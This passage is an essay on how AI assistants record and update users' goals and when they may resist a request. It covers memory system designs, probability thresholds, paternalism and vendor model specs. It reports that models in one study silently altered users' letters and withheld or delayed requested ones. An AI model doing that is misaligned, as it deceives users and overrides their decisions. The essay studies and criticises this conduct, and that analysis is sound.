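Altered letters are harder to detect than refusals. Of the 197 letters about Alex that the models wrote, 71 contained changes nobody had requested. DeepSeek mostly added apologies, self-blame or conciliatory language, so an executive who signed without reading closely could have unintentionally admitted to a mistake. The board emails were worse, since only 9 of 90 did what the founder asked, and 36 announced a pause or delay instead of the decision to stay private.

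Both scenarios are scripted business decisions, and each history fits in a single conversation. Nobody has yet run this test on an assistant that has months of history with its user. The executive also gave no reason for changing course, and models might resist less when a user explains why, as Maya did in June.

### What people did with the altered letter

In Yang's last study, 360 American adults took part in a role-play with an assistant with pre-written replies. They put an imaginary $10,000 into a startup, ranked their reasons for investing, and worked with the assistant on a letter urging others to invest. When the lead investor later withdrew $6,000, every participant chose to pull out completely and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter.

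When the assistant wrote the letter as requested, 88% of people sent it. When it first challenged or resisted their decision, between 47% and 60% did. Asking whether they wanted to hear its view had a similar effect, and 61% sent the letter. Every letter sent in these groups was a real cancellation.

In the remaining group, the assistant presented a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, and didn't point out the difference. People could send it, request changes or hold it back. Of the 60 people, 45 sent the suspension letter and 7 sent a cancellation. On a seven-point scale of how much the assistant questioned their decision, the group rated it 2.57, close to the 2.52 from people whose assistant had complied.

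Eleven of the 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel, while the other 34 said they wanted to suspend the investment. The letter may have persuaded those 34, or they may have adopted its decision as their own after sending it, much as people in the choice blindness experiments defended choices they hadn't made. Yang asked them only after they had sent it, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Their original decision may also not have been firm, since 43% of people whose assistant had complied ended up preferring suspension too.

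The experiment is better evidence about altered letters than about memory. Challenging people with their own earlier reasons didn't reduce sending detectably more than challenging them without those reasons. The altered letter would presumably have worked just as well if the assistant had written it for some other motive. A company that checked only whether users sent a letter could easily miss the alteration, because 87% of people given an altered letter sent it, compared with 88% of those given the letter they asked for.

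## How to record and update a user's goals

A note that reads "wants to be a nurse" has no date, source or indication of how sure the assistant should be, so it lacks most of what an assistant would need to notice that the goal had lapsed. A log of purchases has dates, but it doesn't show the goal when Maya isn't acting on it. Several systems published in 2026 are designed to combine the two approaches. They keep lasting entries about the user, as a person model does, and adjust the weight of those entries based on new behavior.

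### Lasting tastes and passing moods

One way to combine them is to keep two running summaries of the user that change at different speeds. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, do this in a system called VARS. A small language model turns conversations into cards, each with a condition and an action, such as "when solving algebra, show each step." Cards that always apply go into every prompt. The system can show the assistant only a few of the others, so it ranks them by

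score = relevance to the request + (β_L z_L + β_S z_S) · v

Here v is a list of numbers representing the card. The lists z_L and z_S represent the user's long-term and short-term leanings in the same format, and β_L and β_S set how much each counts. The second term is large when a card resembles others that have worked for this user.

Both lists start at zero. They generally move toward the cards the assistant has just used if the user's next message contains a word like "thanks", and away from those cards if it contains "redo". The short-term list also shrinks toward zero with every turn and resets to zero at the start of each session, while the long-term list carries over indefinitely.

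In tests with simulated users working on math and coding, VARS completed about as many tasks as a strong competing system that wrote reflections on past sessions, but with less effort from its users. It seems well suited to habits of style but is less suited to goals, because its long-term list accumulates momentary signals. Each time Maya thanked the assistant for ordering noodles, the list would move a little toward whatever cards had been in use. She could read the cards, but she couldn't check how they were ranked, because the ranking depends on 256 unlabeled numbers.

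ChronoProfiler, a system from Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memories and Beyond*, estimates what lasts from dates instead of reactions. It keeps a list of dated mentions for each entry in a user's profile and calculates three measures:

- Support = 1 − e^(−n/3), where n is the number of mentions.
- Duration = 1 − e^(−d/150), where d is the number of days between the first and last mention.
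- Recency = e^(−r/60), where r is the number of days since the last mention.

The stability score is a weighted average of the three measures, rescaled so that each user's least stable entry gets 0 and the most stable gets 1. A measure gets little weight if it is nearly the same for all of a user's entries.

Suppose Maya mentioned nursing once, on January 15, and placed her fourteen late orders between February 3 and March 30. On March 31, with equal weights and before rescaling, the scores would be:

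| | Training as a nurse | Late-night orders |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Duration | 0 | 0.31 |
| Recency | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.76 |

By this score, her late-night shopping is four times as stable as her career plan. The score reflects how regularly something comes up. That is a good guide to habits but a poor one to goals, because people rarely repeat a plan they consider settled. Asking her about the plan would help a great deal. If she had confirmed it on March 30, its average would have been 0.62.

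The researchers tested ChronoProfiler on photos and videos that seven people had collected over several years, along with the owners' comments. Depending on the model, adding the stability score improved answers by 0.3 to 2.7 points on questions about people's habits and how they had changed. But it made recommendations about 2.4 points worse, perhaps because it emphasized recurring tastes over details that mattered on one occasion. Seven people are too few to show how well it would work for others.

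### Recording the evidence with the claim

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, replace excerpts from past conversations with beliefs about what the user wants now. Their formula for how a belief should change after each interaction is, in simplified form,

new belief in z ∝ P(what the user just did, given z) × Σ P(z, given z′) × old belief in z′

where z is a possible state of the user's preferences now and z′ is a possible earlier state. The sum covers every earlier state and allows for the user having changed since the last interaction. The first factor then adjusts for the new evidence.

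In HabitusMem, a language model rereads the history instead of doing this calculation, and writes records with four fields: a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. The system expresses confidence in words, through the evidence it cites, rather than as a probability. Scope keeps a request for oat milk in one delivery from affecting every later order. Status can be active, superseded or retracted. A claim is retracted when the user asks the assistant to stop using it, even if it is true. For example, if Maya asked the assistant never to bring up her mother again, her June remark would be retracted even though it was still true.

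The model writes only the records relevant to the current request, so it would include a user's taste for gardening when they ask about weekend plans but not when they want a train ticket. On a test of personalized answers, HabitusMem scored nearly five points higher than the best rival memory system with each of two answering models, though both models scored higher when given the user's whole history. Most of the gain came from training HabitusMem to select what the request needed. A version trained to write plain sentences, without evidence, scope or status, scored only 1.3 to 1.9 points lower.

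A further test suggests that the extra fields helped so little because the answering models often failed to use what was recorded. In ten short histories, a user withdrew a preference. HabitusMem marked the withdrawal in all ten records, but one answering model took it into account in only one case and the other in two. When a new preference had replaced the old one, each model answered correctly in nine cases out of ten.

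### Keeping the old goal beside the new one

Some memory programs delete an entry when a newer one contradicts it. Zhang and Wang (2026) object in *TSUBASA* that this erases the history of how someone changed. Their system can add an entry, add detail to an existing one, ignore a trivial remark, or *reconcile* two conflicting entries into a single dated statement of the form "previously preferred X, but as of this date prefers Y." It also converts words like "yesterday" into calendar dates, since a stored "yesterday" soon becomes useless.

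TSUBASA scored nearly 50% higher than the popular program Mem0 at answering questions about long conversations. It also trains the model on questions about the user's history, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to reconciling.

*TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a system that stores each change as a record of the old state, the new state, the type of change, the reason for it and the date the new state took effect. To answer a question, the system finds relevant facts and then follows the changes linked to them. Maya's record in June would show a change from saving for nursing to planning a year abroad, with her remark about her mother as the reason. In all four settings of one benchmark, the system did worst when it could retrieve facts but not changes.

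Both designs can record a conflict as a change of mind too early. In February, TSUBASA might write that Maya "previously preferred saving but now prefers takeaway," although she could want both, at different times of day. TransMem guards against this by collecting possible changes and checking for a shift only once it has several. That is sensible for ambiguous behavior, but it could delay a response to a plain statement like Maya's in June. ChronoProfiler keeps both entries, links them and leaves the conflict open, which seems safer while the evidence is unclear. Once Maya has said what changed, a record of the change is more useful.

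### How interests changed over a month

How often a system should expect such changes depends on how people's interests usually develop. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan et al., 2026) traced 1,554 paths, each following one persona's interest in one category over time. Of these, 77% were reinforced, meaning that the persona kept returning to the category, 13% were diminishing, 8% were emerging, and the rest were short bursts. A system that never dropped an interest would have been right about most of these paths but missed the 13% that faded.

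The personas are based partly on real people's activity. An earlier project at Meta had put social media users with similar interests into groups of about ten, pooled each group's activity, and drawn from each pool to create synthetic users. Jiang and colleagues took 200 of these synthetic users, with more than a million events over 30 days. GPT-5.5 then inferred their preferences and wrote names, careers, messages, chatbot conversations and calendars for them.

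These percentages are therefore weak evidence about how any one person changes. The pooling was meant to prevent anyone from tracing an individual's path, so a persona whose interest seems to fade may combine several people whose interests didn't fade. A lasting preference also entered a profile only after a lot of repeated evidence, which favors interests that people keep returning to. An interest in a category of posts is also not the same as a goal. Maya could stop watching nursing videos because she had started the course.

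Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether models could tell the four kinds of path apart. Their closest test was to ask a question after a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, had expired. GPT-5.5 did best with a written profile that it updated as it read, scoring about 80% and relying on the expired interest 26% of the time. With Mem0, it scored 57% and relied on the expired interest 51% of the time. Agents that could search the user's history relied on the expired interest in 37% to 40% of cases. They could find the evidence but often failed to judge whether it still applied.

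### One midnight purchase

None of the five designs calculates the probability that a user has dropped a goal. The calculation is short. Suppose that in early February the assistant thinks there is a 5% chance that Maya has given up on nursing. She then buys a jumper after midnight, and such a purchase is 2.5 times likelier if she has given up than if she hasn't. The update is easiest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

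1. A 5% chance is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053.
2. The purchase multiplies the odds by 2.5, giving 0.132.
3. Odds of 0.132 are a chance of 0.132 / 1.132, or about 12%.

Three independent purchases would multiply the odds by 2.5 three times, raising the chance that Maya had dropped her plan to about 45%. If all fourteen were independent, the assistant would be more than 99.99% sure of it by the end of March.

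Purchases are independent in this sense if, once we know whether Maya still has the goal, learning about one purchase doesn't change how likely another is. Three purchases in one bad night aren't independent. She may have had an awful shift, bought the jumper to cheer herself up and then kept going. Once she had started, the second and third purchases may have been about as likely whether or not she still wanted to be a nurse. They would then multiply the odds by roughly 1, and the chance would stay near 12%. If the assistant knew about the shift, even the first purchase should count for less, because people who want to be nurses also shop after awful shifts.

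An assistant that models its user as a stream of behaviors will typically make the mistake of counting these three purchases as independent evidence of a goal. The mistake is easy to make because a cluster of purchases does help predict the next one, but the whole cluster may amount to a single observation about the goal. Purchases spread over several weeks are only somewhat more independent, since most of Maya's came after night shifts and so share a context.

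Nights without a purchase are also important evidence, and a log that contains only purchases leaves them out. Suppose Maya buys something on 10% of nights if she still has the goal and on 25% if she has dropped it, which gives the same ratio of 2.5. A night without a purchase then multiplies the odds that she has dropped it by 0.75 / 0.90, or about 0.83, so five such nights cancel out one purchase. If Maya bought something on 14 of the 59 nights in February and March and nothing on the other 45, the chance that she had dropped the goal would be about 84%, even with every night counted as independent.

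The assistant should also become slightly less sure of an old plan as time passes, even if the user has done nothing unusual. If people abandon career plans at the rate American students change majors, roughly 1% do so each month.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose that wrongly assuming Maya still has her goal does ten times as much harm as asking her about it. If the probability that she has dropped it is q, the expected harm of carrying on without asking is 10q times the harm of asking, so the assistant should ask when q is above 10%. If wrongly assuming she has dropped the goal is just as harmful, the assistant should ask only when q is between 10% and 90%. Above 90%, it should assume she has moved on.

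If the assistant followed the rule literally, it would ask about Maya's career because she bought one jumper. The result also depends heavily on the guess of 2.5. If the purchase were only 1.5 times as likely, the chance would rise to only 7% and the assistant would say nothing.

The rule works better when the assistant sets the threshold separately for each decision. The threshold is the harm from asking a question divided by the harm from guessing wrong. When Maya orders noodles, it matters little whether she still wants to be a nurse. If a wrong guess there is only twice as bad as a question, the assistant should not ask until the chance that she no longer wants to be a nurse reaches 50%. Before the assistant pays a deposit for a nursing course, a wrong guess might be 200 times as bad as a question. The threshold is then 0.5%, so the assistant should ask even if she has never bought anything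 after midnight.

The tenth question in a week annoys a user more than the first, so an assistant should save its questions for decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Recognizing doubt and acting on it

Most people seem to want an assistant to behave roughly as this rule suggests. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) showed annotators 500 conversations in five languages and asked which reply they preferred. When the user's preference was established, annotators chose a reply that simply acted on it 90% of the time. When it was uncertain, they did so only 8.5% of the time, and most of their other choices were split almost equally among replies that checked whether the preference still held, asked for more information, or offered options without committing to one. However, the annotators were judging other people's conversations,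 and might have tired of such questions from an assistant they used every day.

Dey and colleagues then gave eight models two tests. In one, the models chose among four replies, two of which used a suitable strategy. In the other, they wrote their own replies.

| State of the preference | Chose a suitable strategy | Used one in their own reply |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 90% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 82% | 37% |
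| Revised | 84% | 48% |

The models could score 50% on the first test by guessing, so their score of 82% somewhat overstates how often they recognized what to do. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew what to do about 65% of the time, still far more often than they did it. When the preference was uncertain, 59% of their own replies mainly acted on it as if it were settled.

The models could carry out the right strategy, and did so on 95% of turns when told which one to use. General instructions, worked examples and an accurate history of the user's preferences didn't reliably get them to choose it themselves. Training them on the strategies people prefer did help, including with kinds of users and conversations that weren't in the training data.

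*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found a similar gap when the doubt was about where a preference applies, not whether the user still has it. Its benchmark has 1,227 pairs of situations in which the preference and the request are the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, the assistant knows that the user insists on hand-poured single-origin coffee, and the user asks for help choosing a drink at a market. In the first situation they can afford their usual coffee, and in the second they have only enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply to both from a list of options, but when it wrote its own answer to the second, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

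Across eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, both written answers were appropriate in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the pairs scored. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs, and about as often in pairs where they had chosen the right replies from a list. The scoring left out pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities, such as "choose X if you're alone and Y if you have company." That is reasonable for this test because the situation was in the conversation, but such an answer might be the best one when a user's circumstances are unclear.

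These results suggest separating the decision to ask from the writing of the reply. One part of the assistant could compare the probability with the threshold and then give the model an explicit instruction, such as "ask whether she still plans to apply." The models in Dey and colleagues' study followed instructions that specific, but a note that a preference was uncertain might have had little effect.

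### One goal, written down

On February 4, the morning after Maya's first late purchase, the record of her goal might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | Train as a nurse, and save money for it |
| Reason | Not stated. Ask if it would affect the advice |
| Source | Maya's own message: "I'm saving to train as a nurse" |
| Date | Stated January 15. Not confirmed since |
| Scope | Plans for study, work and savings. Her request about impulse purchases has a separate entry |
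| Confidence | Certain that she said it. About 88% that she still holds it, down from 95% before the purchase on February 3 |
| Who may change it | Maya may change or delete anything. The assistant may change only the confidence, and must note its evidence |

The reason is deliberately blank because an assistant that filled in "wants to help people" would be inventing part of Maya's life story, and she might later accept that reason as her own. The confidence field has two parts because new evidence can change how likely she is to hold the goal without changing what she said.

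The last field keeps the assistant from rewriting the goal because of a run of purchases. After fourteen late orders, the assistant could become unsure enough of the goal to ask the user about it, but it couldn't replace "train as a nurse" with "enjoys shopping." The field also applies to any background process that condenses old entries, which might otherwise shorten the record to "aspiring nurse" and lose its date and source.

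When Maya writes in June, the assistant closes the entry, adds the date and her explanation in her own words, and links it to a new entry for the year abroad. Her request about impulse purchases stays active, with a note to ask whether she wants the same help while she saves for the trip. If she decides in September that she wants to be a nurse, she can reopen the old entry, which will still include her explanation of why she left.

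## When an assistant may act against the current request

An assistant can use a dated, sourced record of Maya's goal to see what she said and judge how likely she is to still mean it, but the record doesn't determine what the assistant should do when she asks for something that conflicts with the goal.

Usually an assistant consults its user model only to *interpret* a request. If Maya asks in February for courses that start in September, the assistant can search for nursing courses because of what she wrote in January. If she asks for pottery courses and the assistant sends her nursing courses, it is using the same record to *resist* her. Some cases are harder to classify. When she asks for a winter coat, an assistant that knows she is saving might show her the cheaper ones first. That is interpretation if she left the price open, but resistance if she asked for the warmest coats at any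 price. A workable test is to imagine telling her how the record affected the result. If she would say that was what she meant, the assistant was interpreting.

### Four responses and what they cost

When a request conflicts with a stored goal, an assistant has roughly four options:

| Response | When Maya orders noodles at 1:40 a.m. | Cost to her control |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | It places the order | None, though she gets no help with her plan |
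| Comply with a reminder | It places the order and mentions her savings | A little attention, and some pressure if it happens every night |
| Ask first | It mentions her savings and waits for her to confirm | Nothing happens unless she acts again |
| Decline | It doesn't place the order | She has to find another way to order, or go without |

Asking a question interferes more than giving a reminder because it changes what happens if the user doesn't respond. If Maya asks for dinner and puts her phone down, the assistant can still order it after giving a reminder, but a question holds up the order until she answers. Asking which address to use is different, since the assistant can't place the order without knowing. How much a refusal affects Maya depends on her alternatives. She can open the delivery app herself, but if the assistant manages her bank account and passwords, its refusal may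 be nearly final.

An assistant can also give the user something other than what they asked for without saying so, as in Yang's experiment with the altered letter. This is worse than an open refusal, because a user who knows the assistant has refused can argue or go elsewhere.

### The argument for resisting

The case for going beyond a reminder runs roughly as follows:

1. The user set a long-term goal.
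2. The current request would defeat it.
3. The assistant has good evidence of both.
4. So the assistant may resist the request.

The goal Maya set in January can justify acting against her current request only if she still holds it and ranks it above what she is asking for. A person can have a goal without putting it above everything else. For example, someone saving for nursing school can still decide to spend money on a friend's wedding.

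Few requests would defeat a user's goal. Suppose Maya needs $6,000 by September, saves $750 a month and spends $25 on each late order. One order is about 0.4% of what she needs, and all fourteen cost $350, which delays her by about two weeks. A letter giving up her place at nursing school would defeat her goal outright, but her request for it would also be the best evidence the assistant could have that she no longer has that goal. So the more clearly a request defeats a goal, the less safely the assistant can assume that the user still has it. The main exception is a user who doesn't realize what the request will do, such as someone about to miss a deadline, and telling them is usually enough.

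The assistant's doubts also compound. If it is 90% sure that Maya still has the goal, 80% sure that she ranks it above the purchase, and 70% sure that the purchase would seriously damage the goal, and these three claims are independent, it is only about 50% sure that all of them are true.

Even if the premises about what Maya wants and what will happen to her plan were certain, they wouldn't establish what an assistant has a right to do. A bank clerk may be sure that a customer is wasting her savings and still have to hand over the money. On Sugden's view of a person who treats all their choices as their own, the orders are Maya's to make even if she regrets them. The argument needs the further premise that it is acceptable to obstruct people's choices to protect their goals.

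### Soft and hard paternalism

John Stuart Mill rejected that premise for adults in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that a person's own good is a good reason to argue or plead with them, but not a sufficient reason to force them to do anything. He made an exception for someone about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn them and let them decide, unless they are a child, delirious, or too agitated to think.

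Joel Feinberg developed this exception in *Harm to Self* (1986). *Soft paternalism* allows interference with a self-harming choice only when the choice is not substantially voluntary, or when temporary interference is needed to find out whether it is. *Hard paternalism* allows interference even with fully voluntary choices. Feinberg defended the soft kind and doubted that it was really paternalism, since it protects people from things they haven't properly chosen. He also thought a choice should have to meet a higher standard of voluntariness the more dangerous it is and the harder its result is to undo.

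Maya is tired and hungry at 1:40 a.m., but people often choose dinner in that state, and it doesn't make their choice involuntary. Suppose instead that after the same shift she tells the assistant to spend $4,000 of her savings on a holiday. The sum is large, she can't get it back, and a brief delay would show whether she means it. Soft paternalism supports asking her to confirm, or holding the fare until morning if the airline allows it. It gives no reason to refuse if she still wants the holiday after she has slept.

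Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people are so bad at choosing the means to their own ends that governments should sometimes force them to choose better, for instance by banning cigarettes. Her argument is about public laws that are based on evidence about large populations and that voters can contest, so it doesn't carry over to an assistant's guess about one tired woman.

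A better objection is that declining to help isn't force. Mill was concerned with coercion, and a friend who won't drive you to a casino hasn't taken away your freedom to go. The objection holds for many refusals, and an assistant that can't place an order for Maya hasn't stopped her from eating. It is less convincing when the user has handed over so much that she can hardly act without the assistant. The friend also owns the car and has their own life, whereas Maya's assistant is acting in her name with her money. The assistant therefore has less room to refuse for her own good, and more reason to behave much like Lang's adviser, which can argue with its user but can't veto a decision.

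### Asking in advance to be held to a plan

An assistant's resistance to a request is easiest to defend when the user has asked for it beforehand. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their own ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tighten the ropes if he begs to be released. A *Ulysses contract*, named after Odysseus's Latin name, is a request to be held to a plan despite one's later objections. The crew's authority to restrain Odysseus comes from his own instructions, not from their opinion of what is good for him.

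For such a request to justify refusing a later one, it should meet at least these conditions:

- The user made it freely, while thinking clearly, and knew what it would be like to be refused.
- It names the requests it covers and what the assistant may do about them.
- It anticipates the objection, with words such as "even if I tell you to go ahead."
- It applies in circumstances that the assistant can recognize without diagnosing the user's state of mind.
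- It has an end date and a way out.

Maya's January message doesn't meet them, since it permits the assistant to argue but not to refuse.

Some people with bipolar disorder make contracts of this kind with their doctors. Someone who has had several manic episodes may know that when the next one starts, they will feel wonderful, refuse treatment and spend their savings. In a *self-binding directive*, they ask for treatment in that situation even if they object at the time. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, and a judge has to authorize the treatment.

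Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analyzed comments from 565 people with bipolar disorder in a British survey, and 82% of them endorsed self-binding directives. Most of those in favor said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Doctors and relatives are therefore not the only people who want these arrangements, although people who choose to answer a survey about planning for illness may be unusually keen on it.

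There is less evidence about whether the directives work. Trials have mostly tested advance statements that record a patient's wishes without binding the patient. Mark de Jong and colleagues (2016) combined the randomized trials and found that such statements reduced compulsory admissions to hospital by 23%, though results varied. In the large English trial run by Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013), 18% of patients with a joint crisis plan had a compulsory admission, compared with 20% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In a French trial by Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022), people who had recovered from mental illness helped patients write their directives, and 27% of those patients had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the others. These results support planning ahead with someone's help, but they don't show that holding patients to the plan against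 their will adds anything.

The comparison with psychiatry also makes an assistant seem better informed than it is. A patient writing a directive has usually had several episodes and can describe how they begin, and doctors and a judge check whether another has started. An assistant that sees a message sent at 1:40 a.m. has little evidence besides the time.

### Who can release the user

If Maya can cancel her contract whenever she likes, it won't bind her at the moment she made it for. If the assistant decides when to release her, it has to judge whether her change of mind is sincere, and the contract was meant to avoid giving it that power. She could name a friend to decide, but the friend might be asleep or have their own views about nursing.

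Odysseus avoided the problem by having his crew untie him once the ship was out of earshot, a condition that depended on nobody's judgment. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) tested something similar with a bank in the Philippines. Customers could open a savings account that locked their money until a date or an amount they chose, with exceptions for emergencies such as a hospital bill. Of the 710 people offered the account, 28% accepted, which suggests that a sizable minority will accept a restriction when they know the conditions for lifting it. After a year, savings across the whole group, including people who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a comparison group.

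An assistant should probably release a user from an earlier commitment after a delay. Maya could agree that she may cancel at any time, with the cancellation taking effect at noon the next day. This would get her past one bad night and delay her by at most a day and a half if she had really changed her mind. Parfit's Russian nobleman asked for something much stronger when he told his wife never to release him, because he wanted to bind himself against new values rather than a passing state. Mill thought that people should perhaps have some liberty to take back any engagement that doesn't involve money. That seems the right limit here too. A contract can reasonably protect Maya from what she wants at the end of a night shift, but not from what she has come to care about by June.

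### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length report by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, set out the problem before either company's current document existed. They treat alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it favors one of them too much at the expense of another. They want developers to consider users' well-being, not only their immediate preferences, and to respect users' autonomy. This doesn't settle which should prevail when well-being and autonomy conflict, but the four-party view suggests asking who gains from a refusal. A companion chatbot that begs a lonely user not to delete it may give the user's well-being as the reason, but its developer benefits from keeping a customer.

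On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The company wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use judgment where instructions run out while staying faithful to what people intend. Of the spec's five core values, faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and the other four are minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

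OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the gap between what users ask for and what they might want later. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI argues that a model wastes its abilities if it follows instructions only literally, but replaces the user's judgment with its own if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." Its example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can mention this and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. If it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection, it should check with them.

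KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that under OpenAI's new rules on memory, preferences that a model infers from context may likewise never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. The model shouldn't treat a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and it should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. When an action is costly or the situation is unclear, it should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should stop and ask when a supplier's bank details have changed.

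These rules leave little room for a Ulysses contract. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a later instruction overrides a conflicting earlier one from someone of the same rank, and Mowshowitz finds the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged in the new version. So if Maya told ChatGPT in January to refuse her midnight orders, a midnight order would presumably override that instruction. But developers outrank users, so a company could build a savings app on OpenAI's models, let Maya switch on a midnight block, and enforce it through its own instructions. She would then depend on the company to lift the block.

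*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026, instead favors cultivating judgment over writing rules. It lists what Claude should attend to in a request, including the user's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and well-being. Well-being includes the user's long-term flourishing, which Claude should care about without being paternalistic. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concern but should try to fix the bug their way. Claude can also express concern about a legal but very dangerous activity or a risky personal venture, but the decision belongs to the user.

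Askell and Carlsmith are more specific than OpenAI about dependence. They accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. OpenAI addresses dependence mainly through human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

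In the example about learning to code, an earlier statement carries some weight against a later request, so Claude could be more willing than ChatGPT to hold Maya to a plan she had asked it to enforce. But the constitution doesn't say that her wishes in January outweigh her wishes in March, and it warns Claude against assuming too much about what users "really" want. Giving someone a watered-down version of a task without explanation also counts as a failure under the constitution, which rules out the altered letter.

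Both companies leave the hard judgments to the model. OpenAI's model has to decide when raising a regret is appropriate, and Claude has to balance flourishing against autonomy without fixed weights. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems to be one of these, since waiting until morning usually does no harm and many people have been glad they waited. The case of Maya's noodles is harder because she is hungry now. Both companies also admit that their models don't always behave as described, and in Yang's experiments a Claude model withheld most of the letters users asked for.

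### Maya in March and in June

When Maya orders noodles on a March night, both documents support placing the order. The assistant may argue with her about it only if her January request covered dinner after a shift. If she says it didn't, the assistant should stop reminding her about food. When she orders a jumper, the assistant should argue against it once, as she asked, and buy it if she still wants it.

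She may also write at 1:40 a.m. that she is sick of hearing about her savings. The assistant should drop the subject at once. It is less clear whether she meant to cancel the January request for good, so the assistant can ask her the next afternoon. This is in effect a Ulysses contract with a delayed release, and it burdens her very little because only a reminder is at stake.

In June, when she asks for a letter giving up her place at nursing school, the assistant should write that letter, not one asking to defer. If the school allows deferral and she may not know this, the assistant can tell her in a separate sentence, because doing so informs her of her options without trying to keep her in nursing. A draft is easy to undo, but a sent letter may not be, so asking her to confirm before sending it is worth the brief delay. Once she confirms, the assistant should send it.

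Suppose instead that in January she had told the assistant never to help her leave nursing, whatever she said later. In June, it could show her those words and ask whether they still mattered to her. If she said no, it should write the letter, because she made that rule in case she wavered, and she has since decided to leave.
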